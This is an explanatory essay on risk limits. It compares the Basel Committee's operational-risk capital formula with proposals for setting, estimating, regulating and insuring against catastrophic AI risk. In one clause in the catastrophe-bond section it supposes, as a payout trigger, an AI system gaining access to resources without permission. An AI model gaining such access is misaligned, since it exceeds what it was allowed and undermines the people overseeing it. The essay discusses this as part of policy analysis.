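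Individuals have given much higher numbers, often for vaguer events. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. But in the remark, which Axios reported in September 2025, Amodei spoke of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. We therefore can't conclude from his 25% and the experts' 2% that he thinks the same event is about 12 times as likely.

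### Should such probabilities guide policy?

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observations. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor an accepted theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses. They add that a government needs to justify costly restrictions to people who don't share those guesses.

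Forecasters have track records on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, and takes this as some reason to trust AI forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such records reveal little about how well a forecaster estimates tiny probabilities.

A forecaster could overestimate every rare event tenfold and still rank among the best, because the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, barely penalises such errors. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasting f when the true probability is p adds (f − p)² to the expected score. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% therefore adds 0.01, while forecasting 1% when it is 0.1% adds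 only about 0.00008.

A test of only rare events would do better. By the rule of three, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of 60 independent events is probably too pessimistic if none happens. AI models make such tests easier to run, since they can answer thousands of questions. The test would still use smaller disasters, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

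Unreliable numbers may still be worth using. A regulator that allows a release without giving a probability has judged the risk acceptable, but others can't examine that judgement unless the regulator states it. Even a wide range can be informative. If every credible forecaster puts a risk between 0.4% and 3%, an official who treats it as one in a million should have to explain why, though the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction.

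Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk. This works well for cheap measures such as incident reporting. It helps much less in deciding whether to block the release of a valuable system, which may be right if the risk is 3% and wrong if it is one in a million. Their objection is also stronger for extinction than for cyberattacks, where modellers have past cases to start from.

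### When the limit lies inside the range

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues, writing about bank capital, were willing to call results consistent if they were within a factor of ten of each other. By that standard, a modeller who put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.03% would agree with one who put it at 0.3%.

| Limit on annual probability | First modeller (0.03%) | Second modeller (0.3%) |
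|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.1% | Pass | Fail |
| 0.01% | Fail | Fail |

Whether the developer meets a limit of 0.1% depends on which modeller it hires, but the modellers' disagreement would not change the result if the limit were 1% or 0.01%.

Even if the two estimates are combined, the result depends on the method. Their ordinary average is 0.165%, which fails. Their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and a common way to combine small probabilities, is about 0.095%, which passes. If the highest estimate must be below the limit, the most pessimistic modeller's estimate determines the result. A regulator would have to fix the rule before seeing the estimates, or the developer could argue for whichever rule lets it pass.

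The forecasts of AI catastrophe show the same pattern. From the end of 2030 to the end of 2050, the human experts' medians imply an average risk of about 0.09% a year, and the AI models' medians about 0.29%. The banks' standard of 0.1% falls between them.

However, one in a thousand would be a very lax limit for an event that kills at least 800 million people, since it allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year. If the limit were one in a million, the experts' figure would be about 860 times the limit and the AI models' figure nearly 2,900 times. Choosing between the two groups would no longer affect whether the estimated risk exceeded the limit, but the true risk could still be below it if both groups were far too pessimistic.

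These forecasts also cover the whole world over decades, while a developer has to decide about one system. The risk added by that system could be far smaller than the forecasters' disagreement about the total. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to publish preliminary forecasts conditional on which policies governments adopt. Forecasts conditional on the release of a particular system would be closer to what a developer needs.

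## Why did the Basel Committee drop internal models, and did the replacement work?

The Basel Committee dropped internal models for operational risk because it found them too complex and their results too varied to compare across banks. It replaced them with a formula that outsiders can check against a bank's accounts. Under identical rules, two banks with the same accounts and the same past losses now get the same capital figure, which the models never guaranteed. But the formula doesn't estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, it responds only weakly to risk, and national authorities are allowed to switch off the part that depends on losses.

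### From benchmark to abolition

The Committee's first proposal, in October 2014, left internal models alone and suggested new versions of the simpler methods, which set a bank's capital requirement as a percentage of its income. According to Credit Suisse's comment on the later proposal, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the industry expected in 2014 that a better standard formula would serve as a benchmark for the models.

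The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed abolishing the internal model approach, after the Committee had reviewed how banks modelled operational risk and how much capital they held as a result. It argued that complex models and widely differing practices had made risk-weighted assets more variable and eroded confidence in capital ratios. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, so if two banks calculate risk-weighted assets differently, an investor can't tell from their ratios which one is safer.

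The Basel Committee (2016) was blunter in its press release, where it called the modelling of operational risk for regulatory capital "unduly complex" and said that some banks using the approach held too little capital.

The final standard followed in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) traces the problem to the financial crisis, when many people lost faith in the ratios that banks reported. According to Deutsche Bundesbank (2018), the whole reform aimed to make results less variable and reduce model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model.

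The Committee abolished internal models for operational risk, but for credit and market risk it only restricted them and put a floor under their results. The difference makes sense because a bank can compare a market risk model's forecasts with its trading results every day, but it cannot check its estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year operational loss.

The Committee gave banks little evidence for its reasons. Credit Suisse complained that the 2016 paper contained no supporting data, and that none of its three questions to the industry was about whether to withdraw internal models. The Committee's complaint about variable results is easy to believe, because modellers disagreed widely even when they used the same losses. Its claim that some banks held too little capital is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much would have been enough.

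### The formula

The calculation starts from the business indicator, a proxy for the size of a bank's operations. The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach* defines it as the sum of three components averaged over three years: interest, leases and dividends; services, which are mainly fees; and financial gains or losses. A trading loss adds as much to the indicator as a trading gain of the same size. Under the older simple methods, a bank could use losses in one business to reduce the charge on another, even though trading losses do not make a bank's processes safer.

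The bank then adds up 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The sum is the business indicator component (BIC).

Past losses enter through the loss component, LC, which is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the last ten years. A multiplier compares the two components:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

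capital = BIC × multiplier

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When the two components are equal, the bracket equals e and the multiplier is 1. A bank with no losses has a multiplier of ln(1.718), or about 0.54, so even a perfect record reduces required capital by less than half. The multiplier has no upper limit, but it rises slowly because of the logarithm.

A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €1.47 billion, which is 12% of the first €1 billion plus 15% of the remaining €9 billion. The table shows its capital at different levels of past losses.

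| Average losses per year | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €50 million | €0.75 billion | 0.83 | €1.23 billion |
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 1.01 | €1.48 billion |
| €200 million | €3 billion | 1.25 | €1.84 billion |
| €400 million | €6 billion | 1.57 | €2.31 billion |

At the upper end of the table, each doubling of losses raises capital by about a quarter, and no doubling can raise it by more than about 26%. A single €1 billion penalty would raise the ten-year average annual loss from €100 million to €200 million, and capital by about €360 million. The increase would last ten years, then end all at once when the penalty dropped out of the average.

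The Basel Committee also requires banks to count every loss of at least €20,000, although supervisors may raise that minimum to €100,000 for larger banks. A bank whose loss records don't meet the Committee's standard must hold capital of at least its full BIC, so it can't use poor records to claim a low multiplier. For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, losses normally don't affect the charge, which is a flat 12% of the indicator.

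### The formula and the model on one bank

The example bank, which has ten losses a year above €1 million, illustrates the change. Suppose its business indicator is about €3.5 billion, which gives a BIC of €500 million, and its recorded losses match its true average. The last column uses the single-loss approximation.

| Tail parameter | Average losses per year | Capital from the model | Capital from the formula | Annual chance that losses exceed the formula's capital |
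|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | €20 million | €100 million | €434 million | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.70 | €33 million | €631 million | €500 million | 1 in 720 |
| 0.86 | €71 million | €2.75 billion | €635 million | 1 in 180 |

The model's figure rises 27-fold from the first row to the last, while the formula's rises by less than half. If the tail is as heavy as in the last row, the formula leaves the bank with less than a quarter of the capital needed to meet the 99.9% standard. In the first row, the formula's figure is more than four times the capital needed.

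The bank could not reliably tell from ten years of records which row it was in, so it could not have used the model to do much better, even though the result looks like a serious failure.

The formula would probably respond even less in practice than the table suggests. When losses are heavy-tailed, most decades do not include the enormous loss that raises the true average, so most banks would record losses below that average.

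### Objections to the 2016 draft

Much of the published criticism concerns the 2016 draft, which differed from the final rule in important ways. According to Mignola and colleagues, the draft had five bands, with rates rising from 11% to 29%. It also gave large losses extra weight. A bank would have multiplied its average annual losses by 7 for events of up to €10 million, by 14 for events between €10 million and €100 million, and by 19 for events above €100 million.

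ORX, the loss-data association, asked 54 banks in March 2016 how the draft would affect their capital requirements. Three-quarters would have needed more capital. The median increase was 33% overall, about 63% for European banks and about 3% for American banks. Together, the banks would have needed another €115 billion, or 55% more than they held. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, had said that most banks should see a "relatively neutral" effect.

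The Committee then lowered the rates, which cut the BIC for a bank with a business indicator of €40 billion by about a third, from €9.24 billion in the draft to €6.27 billion in the final standard. ORX's estimates of extra capital are therefore a poor guide to the rule that took effect.

ORX also measured capital as a share of each bank's income and found that this share would vary more between banks under the draft than before in every region except Australia. This counts against a reform meant to make banks comparable, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Some banks in the sample already used the old percentage-of-income methods, so their capital necessarily tracked their income. The draft was also designed to apply a higher rate to large banks, which ORX thought might explain much of the spread. ORX conceded that a perfect test of comparability would require knowing each bank's "true"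 capital.

ORX also made a decisive objection to the jumps in the weights at €10 million and €100 million. One extra euro of loss could change the loss component by up to 10%, so a bank would have had a strong reason to record a loss of €99.9 million instead of €100.1 million. The final formula has no such jumps because it multiplies every euro of loss above the reporting minimum by 15.

Credit Suisse objected that the draft did not take banks' insurance into account. The final rule lets a bank subtract insurance payments from its losses, but only after it receives the money. This also addresses the old concern that insurers might dispute a claim.

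### A simulation that favoured the models

Mignola and colleagues tested the draft formula on simulated banks. They chose 134 realistic combinations of loss frequency and severity, and for each they simulated ten years of losses 100 times. They gave each simulated bank an income drawn from the range ORX observed among banks with similar losses. Then they calculated capital both with the formula and by fitting a curve to the simulated losses.

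The formula's results varied considerably more, because the formula depended mainly on income, and banks with similar losses can have very different incomes. For two banks of the same size with the same average losses, the results could differ by at most 50%, even if one bank had only small losses and the other only huge ones. The 99.9th percentile of losses differed between such banks by a factor of more than 30.

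In a second set of examples, the draft's capital ranged from about the 99th percentile of a bank's annual losses, enough for a once-in-a-century year, to beyond the 99.9999th, enough for a once-in-a-million-years one.

The comparison of variability is biased toward the models, because the researchers simulated losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution to them. A real bank doesn't know which distribution its losses follow. A fairer test would have given the same simulated losses to several teams and let each choose its own distribution. The finding about percentiles doesn't have this problem, because there the researchers compared the formula with the true answer.

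The main critics were also not independent of one another. Cope worked for Credit Suisse, and the simulations used ORX's survey data. These links don't make their arguments wrong, but agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations.

*Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) lists similar faults in the proposal: unstable results, insensitivity to risk, and a possible link to risk across the banking system. It also criticises an earlier Basel Committee model that led to the formula. It proposes keeping internal models but standardising how banks build them.

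### What the final rule did not fix

The final formula takes even less account of severity than the draft did. In the earlier example, the bank had an indicator of €10 billion and average losses of €200 million. Under the draft, its capital would have been €1.62 billion if all its losses were below €10 million, and €2.33 billion if they were all above €100 million. Under the final rule, it is €1.84 billion in both cases. A thousand small card frauds count as much as one large fine of the same total. The Committee gained stability by ignoring the size of individual losses, which is the best evidence of a heavy tail.

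Better controls still don't lower a bank's capital requirement quickly. Mignola and colleagues imagine two identical banks that find the same weakness. One spends heavily to repair it and the other does nothing, yet both have similar capital requirements for many years. If the bank in the worked example cut its losses from €200 million to €100 million tomorrow, its capital requirement would take ten years to fall from €1.84 billion to €1.48 billion. This is a fair objection, but under the old system American banks usually had to wait for their loss records to improve too.

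Capital requirements still rise faster than a bank's size, though less steeply than in the draft. Two separate banks with indicators of €20 billion each have a combined BIC of €5.94 billion. If they merge and their activities don't change, the BIC rises to €6.27 billion, about 6% more. Under the draft, the merger would have added 14%.

Credit Suisse raised another problem, which the Committee did not remove. Income tends to fall in a recession, when the largest operational losses tend to appear, so the capital requirement could shrink as the danger grows. The three-year average slows this effect, and counting trading losses as positive amounts helps a little. ORX could not test how the formula would behave in a crisis because there were too few years of loss records.

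### In defence of the formula

The dispute is partly about which kind of comparability matters. The formula necessarily gives banks with the same inputs the same capital requirement, provided countries apply it in the same way. The critics are right that it does badly at making equally risky banks hold equal capital. But nobody can see a bank's true risk, so no supervisor could have confirmed that the internal models achieved this either.

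Outsiders can check the first kind, a practical advantage that the critics underrate. According to the BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach*, every bank must publish each item in its business indicator for three years, and banks with an indicator above €1 billion must also publish their annual losses for ten. An analyst can use these disclosures to check the capital figure in minutes. Nobody outside a bank could check a simulation built on its confidential losses and its managers' opinions.

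The formula also requires only data that banks have. Ten years of records are enough to calculate a ten-year average, though not to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Many banks disliked such a long window because old losses may be a poor guide to the business today. ORX's own analysis of 28 banks supports the Committee's choice, since a five-year window made the draft's loss component about twice as variable over time as a ten-year one.

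Credit Suisse cited a study in which two Federal Reserve economists found that a bank's past losses help to predict its exposure to very large losses. Credit Suisse reasonably doubted that results from American banks would hold elsewhere, but it offered no evidence that they don't.

Even Mignola and colleagues blamed the old standard for much of the trouble. They wrote that the 99.9th percentile "essentially guaranteed" unstable and incomparable results, and that banks then made their models more complicated to try to stabilize the results. Credit Suisse agreed that the percentile was too ambitious. They preferred to repair the approach with a lower percentile, industry benchmarks and a narrower choice of methods.

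The Committee could have kept some sensitivity to risk by having banks model losses at the 95th percentile, and used a standard formula to flag banks whose results looked odd. But if a bank's model gave €600 million and the formula gave €1.5 billion, the supervisor would have to decide which figure to believe without better data than the bank's. If supervisors always chose the formula's figure, banks might as well use the formula from the start.

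### Setting the multiplier to one

The final standard weakens both of the Committee's main claims for the formula by letting national supervisors set the loss multiplier to one for every bank in their country. Banks there must still publish their losses, but the losses don't affect their capital requirements.

For the bank with an indicator of €10 billion, capital would then be €1.47 billion whatever its loss record. Without the option, it would hold €0.80 billion after ten years with no losses and €2.31 billion after ten years with losses averaging €400 million a year. The bank's requirement can therefore depend on which country supervises it, and a country that uses the option gives up the sensitivity to losses that the Committee had advertised in 2016.

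There are respectable reasons to use it. The capital requirement no longer jumps after a large fine, and misconduct in a business the bank may have since closed no longer raises it for a decade. The bank also has no incentive to dispute whether something counts as an operational loss. But with the multiplier fixed, the rule looks much like the simplest method in Basel II, which set capital at 15% of gross income. The bank in the example must hold capital equal to 14.7% of its business indicator. ORX found that gross income explained 96% of the variation in the indicator across its sample, so the new measure of size was nearly the same as the old one.

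### The EU, the UK and the US in late 2026

The Committee's text took effect in January 2023, but each authority decides when and how to adopt it. The European Union has applied its version since January 2025 and fixes the multiplier at one. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also chose to fix the multiplier at one and scheduled its rules to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The replacement formula is simple, but its inputs still need long definitions. PwC's *EBA publishes final draft RTS and ITS on operational risk calculation* describes how the European Banking Authority had to clarify the treatment of leased assets, derivatives that produce income resembling interest, and mergers. In March 2026 the Basel Committee amended the standard to clarify how rental income from investment properties enters the indicator, as A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework*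 (2026) reports. ORX had raised a question about rental income ten years earlier. A regulator can settle accounting questions like these with a sentence, but it could not settle an argument about a tail parameter that way.

The United States has been the slowest to change. Its largest banks still calculate their capital requirements in two ways, one of which uses internal models. On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, proposed to replace both with a single approach based on standard methods for operational and credit risk. It would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). An abandoned 2023 proposal would have started at $100 billion (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).

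The American proposal has no loss multiplier. A bank would multiply its business indicator component by 12.5 to get its risk-weighted assets for operational risk (Holland & Knight, 2026). Multiplying by 12.5 only converts capital into risk-weighted assets, because the basic minimum is 8% of those assets and 12.5 is the inverse of 8%. The proposal would also lower the charge for investment management and treasury services, which Simpson Thacher describes as activities with historically lower operational risk. This partly addresses a complaint ORX's members made in 2016, that the formula did not distinguish between lines of business.

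Banks in the next two size categories could stay out of the new regime, which would let foreign banks avoid the operational risk charge on their American business (Clancy, 2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*). The proposal also set no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, expected this to make it hard for risk teams to get money for the work.

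The regulators took comments until June 18, 2026. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the central bank should vote on the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The internal model approach was therefore still part of American law nine years after the Basel Committee's decision.

### Where the models survived

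The Committee stopped letting banks use internal models to set their minimum capital requirement, which Basel rules call "Pillar 1", but banks kept using the models for other purposes. Under "Pillar 2", or supervisory review, a bank assesses for itself how much capital it needs, and its supervisor can demand more than the minimum. Banks also estimate operational losses in stress tests, which check whether they could survive a severe recession or market crash.

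Credit Suisse wrote in 2016 that at many banks these uses already mattered far more than setting the minimum. It expected large banks to keep modelling, and paying for it, and predicted that their models would become more diverse once the Committee stopped setting requirements for them. If that happened, the variation that had troubled the Committee would have continued where fewer outsiders could see it.

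Mignola and colleagues feared that the formula would make banks' internal models pointless even in supervisory review. They explained that in most countries supervisors can add to the formula's minimum but not reduce it. If the formula gives €1.47 billion and a bank's own model gives €1 billion, the bank still holds €1.47 billion and has little reason to maintain an expensive model. If the model gives €2 billion, the supervisor may ask for the difference. The final standard's lower rates reduce this problem but don't remove it.

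The overlap between the formula and the stress tests is still disputed. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint trades comment on regulatory capital* (2026), American bank trade groups argued that the proposed rules and the stress tests partly cover the same risks, so banks would hold too much capital for operational risk. The groups have an obvious interest in lower requirements. But if a stress test adds capital for a large legal settlement and the formula already covers legal losses, a bank may have to hold capital twice for part of the same risk.

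Errors do less damage in these roles. If a model's estimate is off by a factor of three, managers may still learn which problem to fix first, but the same error in a binding capital requirement would set it at a third of what the bank needs, or three times as much.

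## Who bears the loss, and who should set the limit?

When a bank suffers an operational loss, its capital covers the loss and its shareholders bear most of the cost. After an AI catastrophe, money couldn't reverse mass deaths or restore control of the system, and most of the people harmed would have no connection with the company responsible. The public therefore has a stronger claim to set the limit for AI than it had for banks, but in practice it has less say, because AI developers often both choose the limit and judge whether they meet it.

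### What capital can't repair

If the example bank holds €631 million against operational risk and loses €500 million to a fraud, its shareholders are poorer but its depositors still get their money. An AI developer with the same reserve could compensate the victims of a large theft, but it could not undo a pandemic.

The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change* (2024) that even in banking, capital is a poor response to some operational failures, such as cyberattacks, computer breakdowns and storm damage. Nobody can measure the probability of these events well, a failure can spread from one bank to another through shared technology, and capital won't get a payment system running again. Allen would have banks hold a simpler cushion of shareholders' money that doesn't depend on a risk estimate, while supervisors set minimum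 technical standards, collect reports of near misses and prepare emergency tools. Severe AI failures have more in common with the failures Allen describes than with fraud.

The worst AI harms would also cost more than any company could pay. In 1980, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed spending up to $5 million to avert one early death from a reactor accident. At $5 million each, 800 million deaths would cost $4,000 trillion, more than 30 times the world's annual economic output.

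A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, which weakens their financial reason to prevent larger harms. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the owners ten times their expected loss. They may still pay for it, since they and their families could be among the victims.

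Banks have a milder version of this problem. As Allen recounts, regulators began to worry in the 1970s that one bank's mismanagement could hurt other banks, even in other countries, and they formed the Basel Committee after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Committee later set the 99.9% standard itself.

### Who should choose the number?

The best argument for letting developers set the limit is that they know their systems better than anyone else and can act before a legislature does. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds for now, but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them eventually.

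Competition is the main objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would quickly take their place and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). If so, a developer's published tolerance may reflect what its rivals accept more than what its own staff consider safe. A developer that also estimates the risk has the same reason to keep the estimate low as the bank managers who described their own disasters.

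Governments usually set the limit in other dangerous industries. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk after weighing it against the technology's benefits, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. The case for having governments set the limit for AI rests on consent, because someone who never uses a model can still die in an attack that it made possible, and can influence that risk only through a government.

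But a government can set a limit without being able to tell whether anyone meets it, as happened with the banks. Limits also differ between countries. Behrens and Özcan give the threshold for reactor failure as one in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and one in 100,000 in France. A reactor stays in the country that licensed it, although its fallout may spread, whereas people everywhere can use an AI model released under the laxer rule.

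Governments also tend to act late. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

A third possibility is for developers to analyse the risk and a public authority to decide whether it is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe one version, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances fixed in advance. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers and judges each plant separately. The operator submits a case that lists the hazards and shows that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

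This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge without letting the developer approve its own product. But the regulator depends on information from the company it is judging, and needs staff who can tell when a risk model is wrong. The arrangement still seems the best of the three for AI, provided the authority fixes the tolerance before it sees the estimate.

### How American regulators chose nuclear safety goals

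Early U.S. nuclear regulators required cautious reactor designs without stating how much risk remained. They had no method for estimating it until 1975. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how they then chose numerical safety goals, and calls the choice of criteria a predominantly "social and political task".

In 1976, the NRC's advisory committee suggested limiting the chance of a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, to one in a million per reactor-year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the committee drew up a fuller set of limits, some based on risks that people already accepted. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper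 limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC's final policy, in 1986, also started from existing risks. Under it, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. The NRC also set a 0.1% limit for cancer deaths within ten miles. If other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year, the first limit is one in two million a year.

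The NRC also proposed a guideline of one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. A 1983 draft had limited large core melts to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The final policy left out the core-melt limit, but the advisers kept recommending it.

Under its 1986 policy, the NRC used its safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations were strict enough. Plants still had to comply with the engineering rules, and the goals could not be the only basis for a licence. This was looser than the requirement Behrens and Özcan describe, that American operators must demonstrate that they meet the core-damage and large-release figures. A regulator can more safely use an uncertain estimate to judge its regulations than to pass or fail one plant.

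The 1983 version of the nuclear goals excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk. The goals therefore offer little guidance on deliberate misuse, which is a large part of the risk from AI and one of the hardest parts of the problem.

### One in a billion flight-hours

The American rule for large aircraft, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". In practice, that means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains that this number rests partly on a guess, despite its apparent precision.

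Regulators began with a target of one in 10 million per flight-hour for catastrophic failures of all of an aircraft's systems together. Nobody could tell whether a design met that target without analysing every system at once. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 10 million) / 100 = 1 in a billion

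The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation. If the regulators had assumed 50 conditions, the standard would be one in 500 million.

Manufacturers show that they comply with the rule by doing a safety assessment. They list the ways systems could fail, classify each failure by how severe its effects would be, and estimate probabilities for the most severe. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the estimated probability is low.

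The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't require a probability where nobody can calculate one. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some cabin safety equipment because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, the FAA accepts particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

Accidents caused by system failures have also exposed gaps in the standard, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules in response. Some of the accidents happened partly because the old rules did too little about latent faults, which nobody notices when they occur. Under those rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which one latent fault and one further failure would together cause a catastrophe. AI regulators could learn from small failures in the same way, but they can't wait for a catastrophe before tightening their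 rules.

### Proposed limits for AI

Russell has proposed the best-known numerical limit for AI. In the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in 10 million a year. He argues that extinction would be far worse, so its acceptable chance should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast gives the less strict figure, one in 100 million.

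The starting point of one in 10 million is questionable because it is a thousand times stricter than the core-melt figure that the NRC's advisers recommended, and a hundred times stricter than the French one. The result is easier to defend in terms of expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million annual chance of extinction means an average of 80 deaths a year, and one in a billion means eight. Many ordinary technologies kill more people than that, though none of them could also prevent every future generation from being born.

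The NRC's 0.1% rule would allow a one-in-two-million chance of extinction a year, 50 times Russell's less strict figure. The rule limits each person's risk to one in two million a year, and because extinction kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. The rule is so much more lenient because it ignores how many people would die together.

Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That implies a current risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. These comparisons are good evidence that people would reject such odds, but weaker evidence that the odds are right, because nobody can check them the way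 engineers check a reactor part.

The table uses the rule of three to show how much failure-free experience it would take to confirm each limit.

| Limit | Experience needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | 300 years with 100 reactors |
| Large radioactive release: 1 in a million per reactor-year | 3 million reactor-years | 30,000 years with 100 reactors |
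| All aircraft systems: 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | 30 million flight-hours | 3 years for a fleet flying 10 million hours a year |
| One aircraft failure condition: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion flight-hours | 300 years for the same fleet |
| Extinction from AI: 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years | 300 million years |

Only the overall aviation target could be confirmed by experience within a few years. A hundred reactors operating exactly at the core-melt limit would average one melt a century. The Three Mile Island accident fits that rate, but it would also fit a rate several times higher. For most of these limits, engineers have to rely on models built from the failure rates of parts they can test. Touzet and colleagues note that when the US Navy certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, it does not accept probability estimates as evidence, because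 nobody can verify them.

A limit for the whole world also has to be divided up, as aviation regulators found. If 50 new models a year each carried the full allowed risk of one in 100 million, their combined risk would be one in two million. The NRC's advisers supported the principle that no single issue should take up more than about a tenth of any safety objective. Russell's proposal has no such rule, although Russell has asked governments to set separate limits for each type of consequence.

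### What insurers could add

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason not to underestimate the risk. Gabriel Weil, writing in the magazine that published Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their safety assessments.

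Developers struggle to buy that much insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable data on AI losses, much as banks lacked data on their largest losses.

Cyber insurance shows how slowly such a market can grow. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that American insurance claims for cyber incidents totaled only about $3 billion in 2023. The White House had estimated the annual cost of malicious cyber activity at $57 billion to $109 billion as early as 2016. One reason for the gap is that a single attack can hit many policyholders at once, so an insurer can't count on most of its customers going a year without a claim.

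AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want that 2% back, plus four to six times as much again for taking on a risk they understand poorly:

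2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The 2% is an assumption, and the market price would not reveal the true figure. Investors who demanded 12% might expect to lose 2% a year and want another 10% for taking the risk, or expect to lose 4% and want another 8%. A disaster caused by AI would probably also push down the price of AI shares, so investors who owned those shares as well as the bonds would demand a higher return on the bonds even if they thought a disaster unlikely. Still, if developers with similar bonds had to pay very different returns, that would show which of them investors considered more dangerous.

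Someone must also define the catastrophe that triggers payment. Relying on a court ruling would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, would be quicker, but the event might not be a reliable sign of disaster. Basing payment on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes about blame, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

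Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an annual exercise for AI modelled on the American terrorism insurance programme, which Daniel Carpenter had already used as a precedent in *Dark Speculation*. The government has required all but the smallest insurers to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those insurers respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In an earlier modelled case, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

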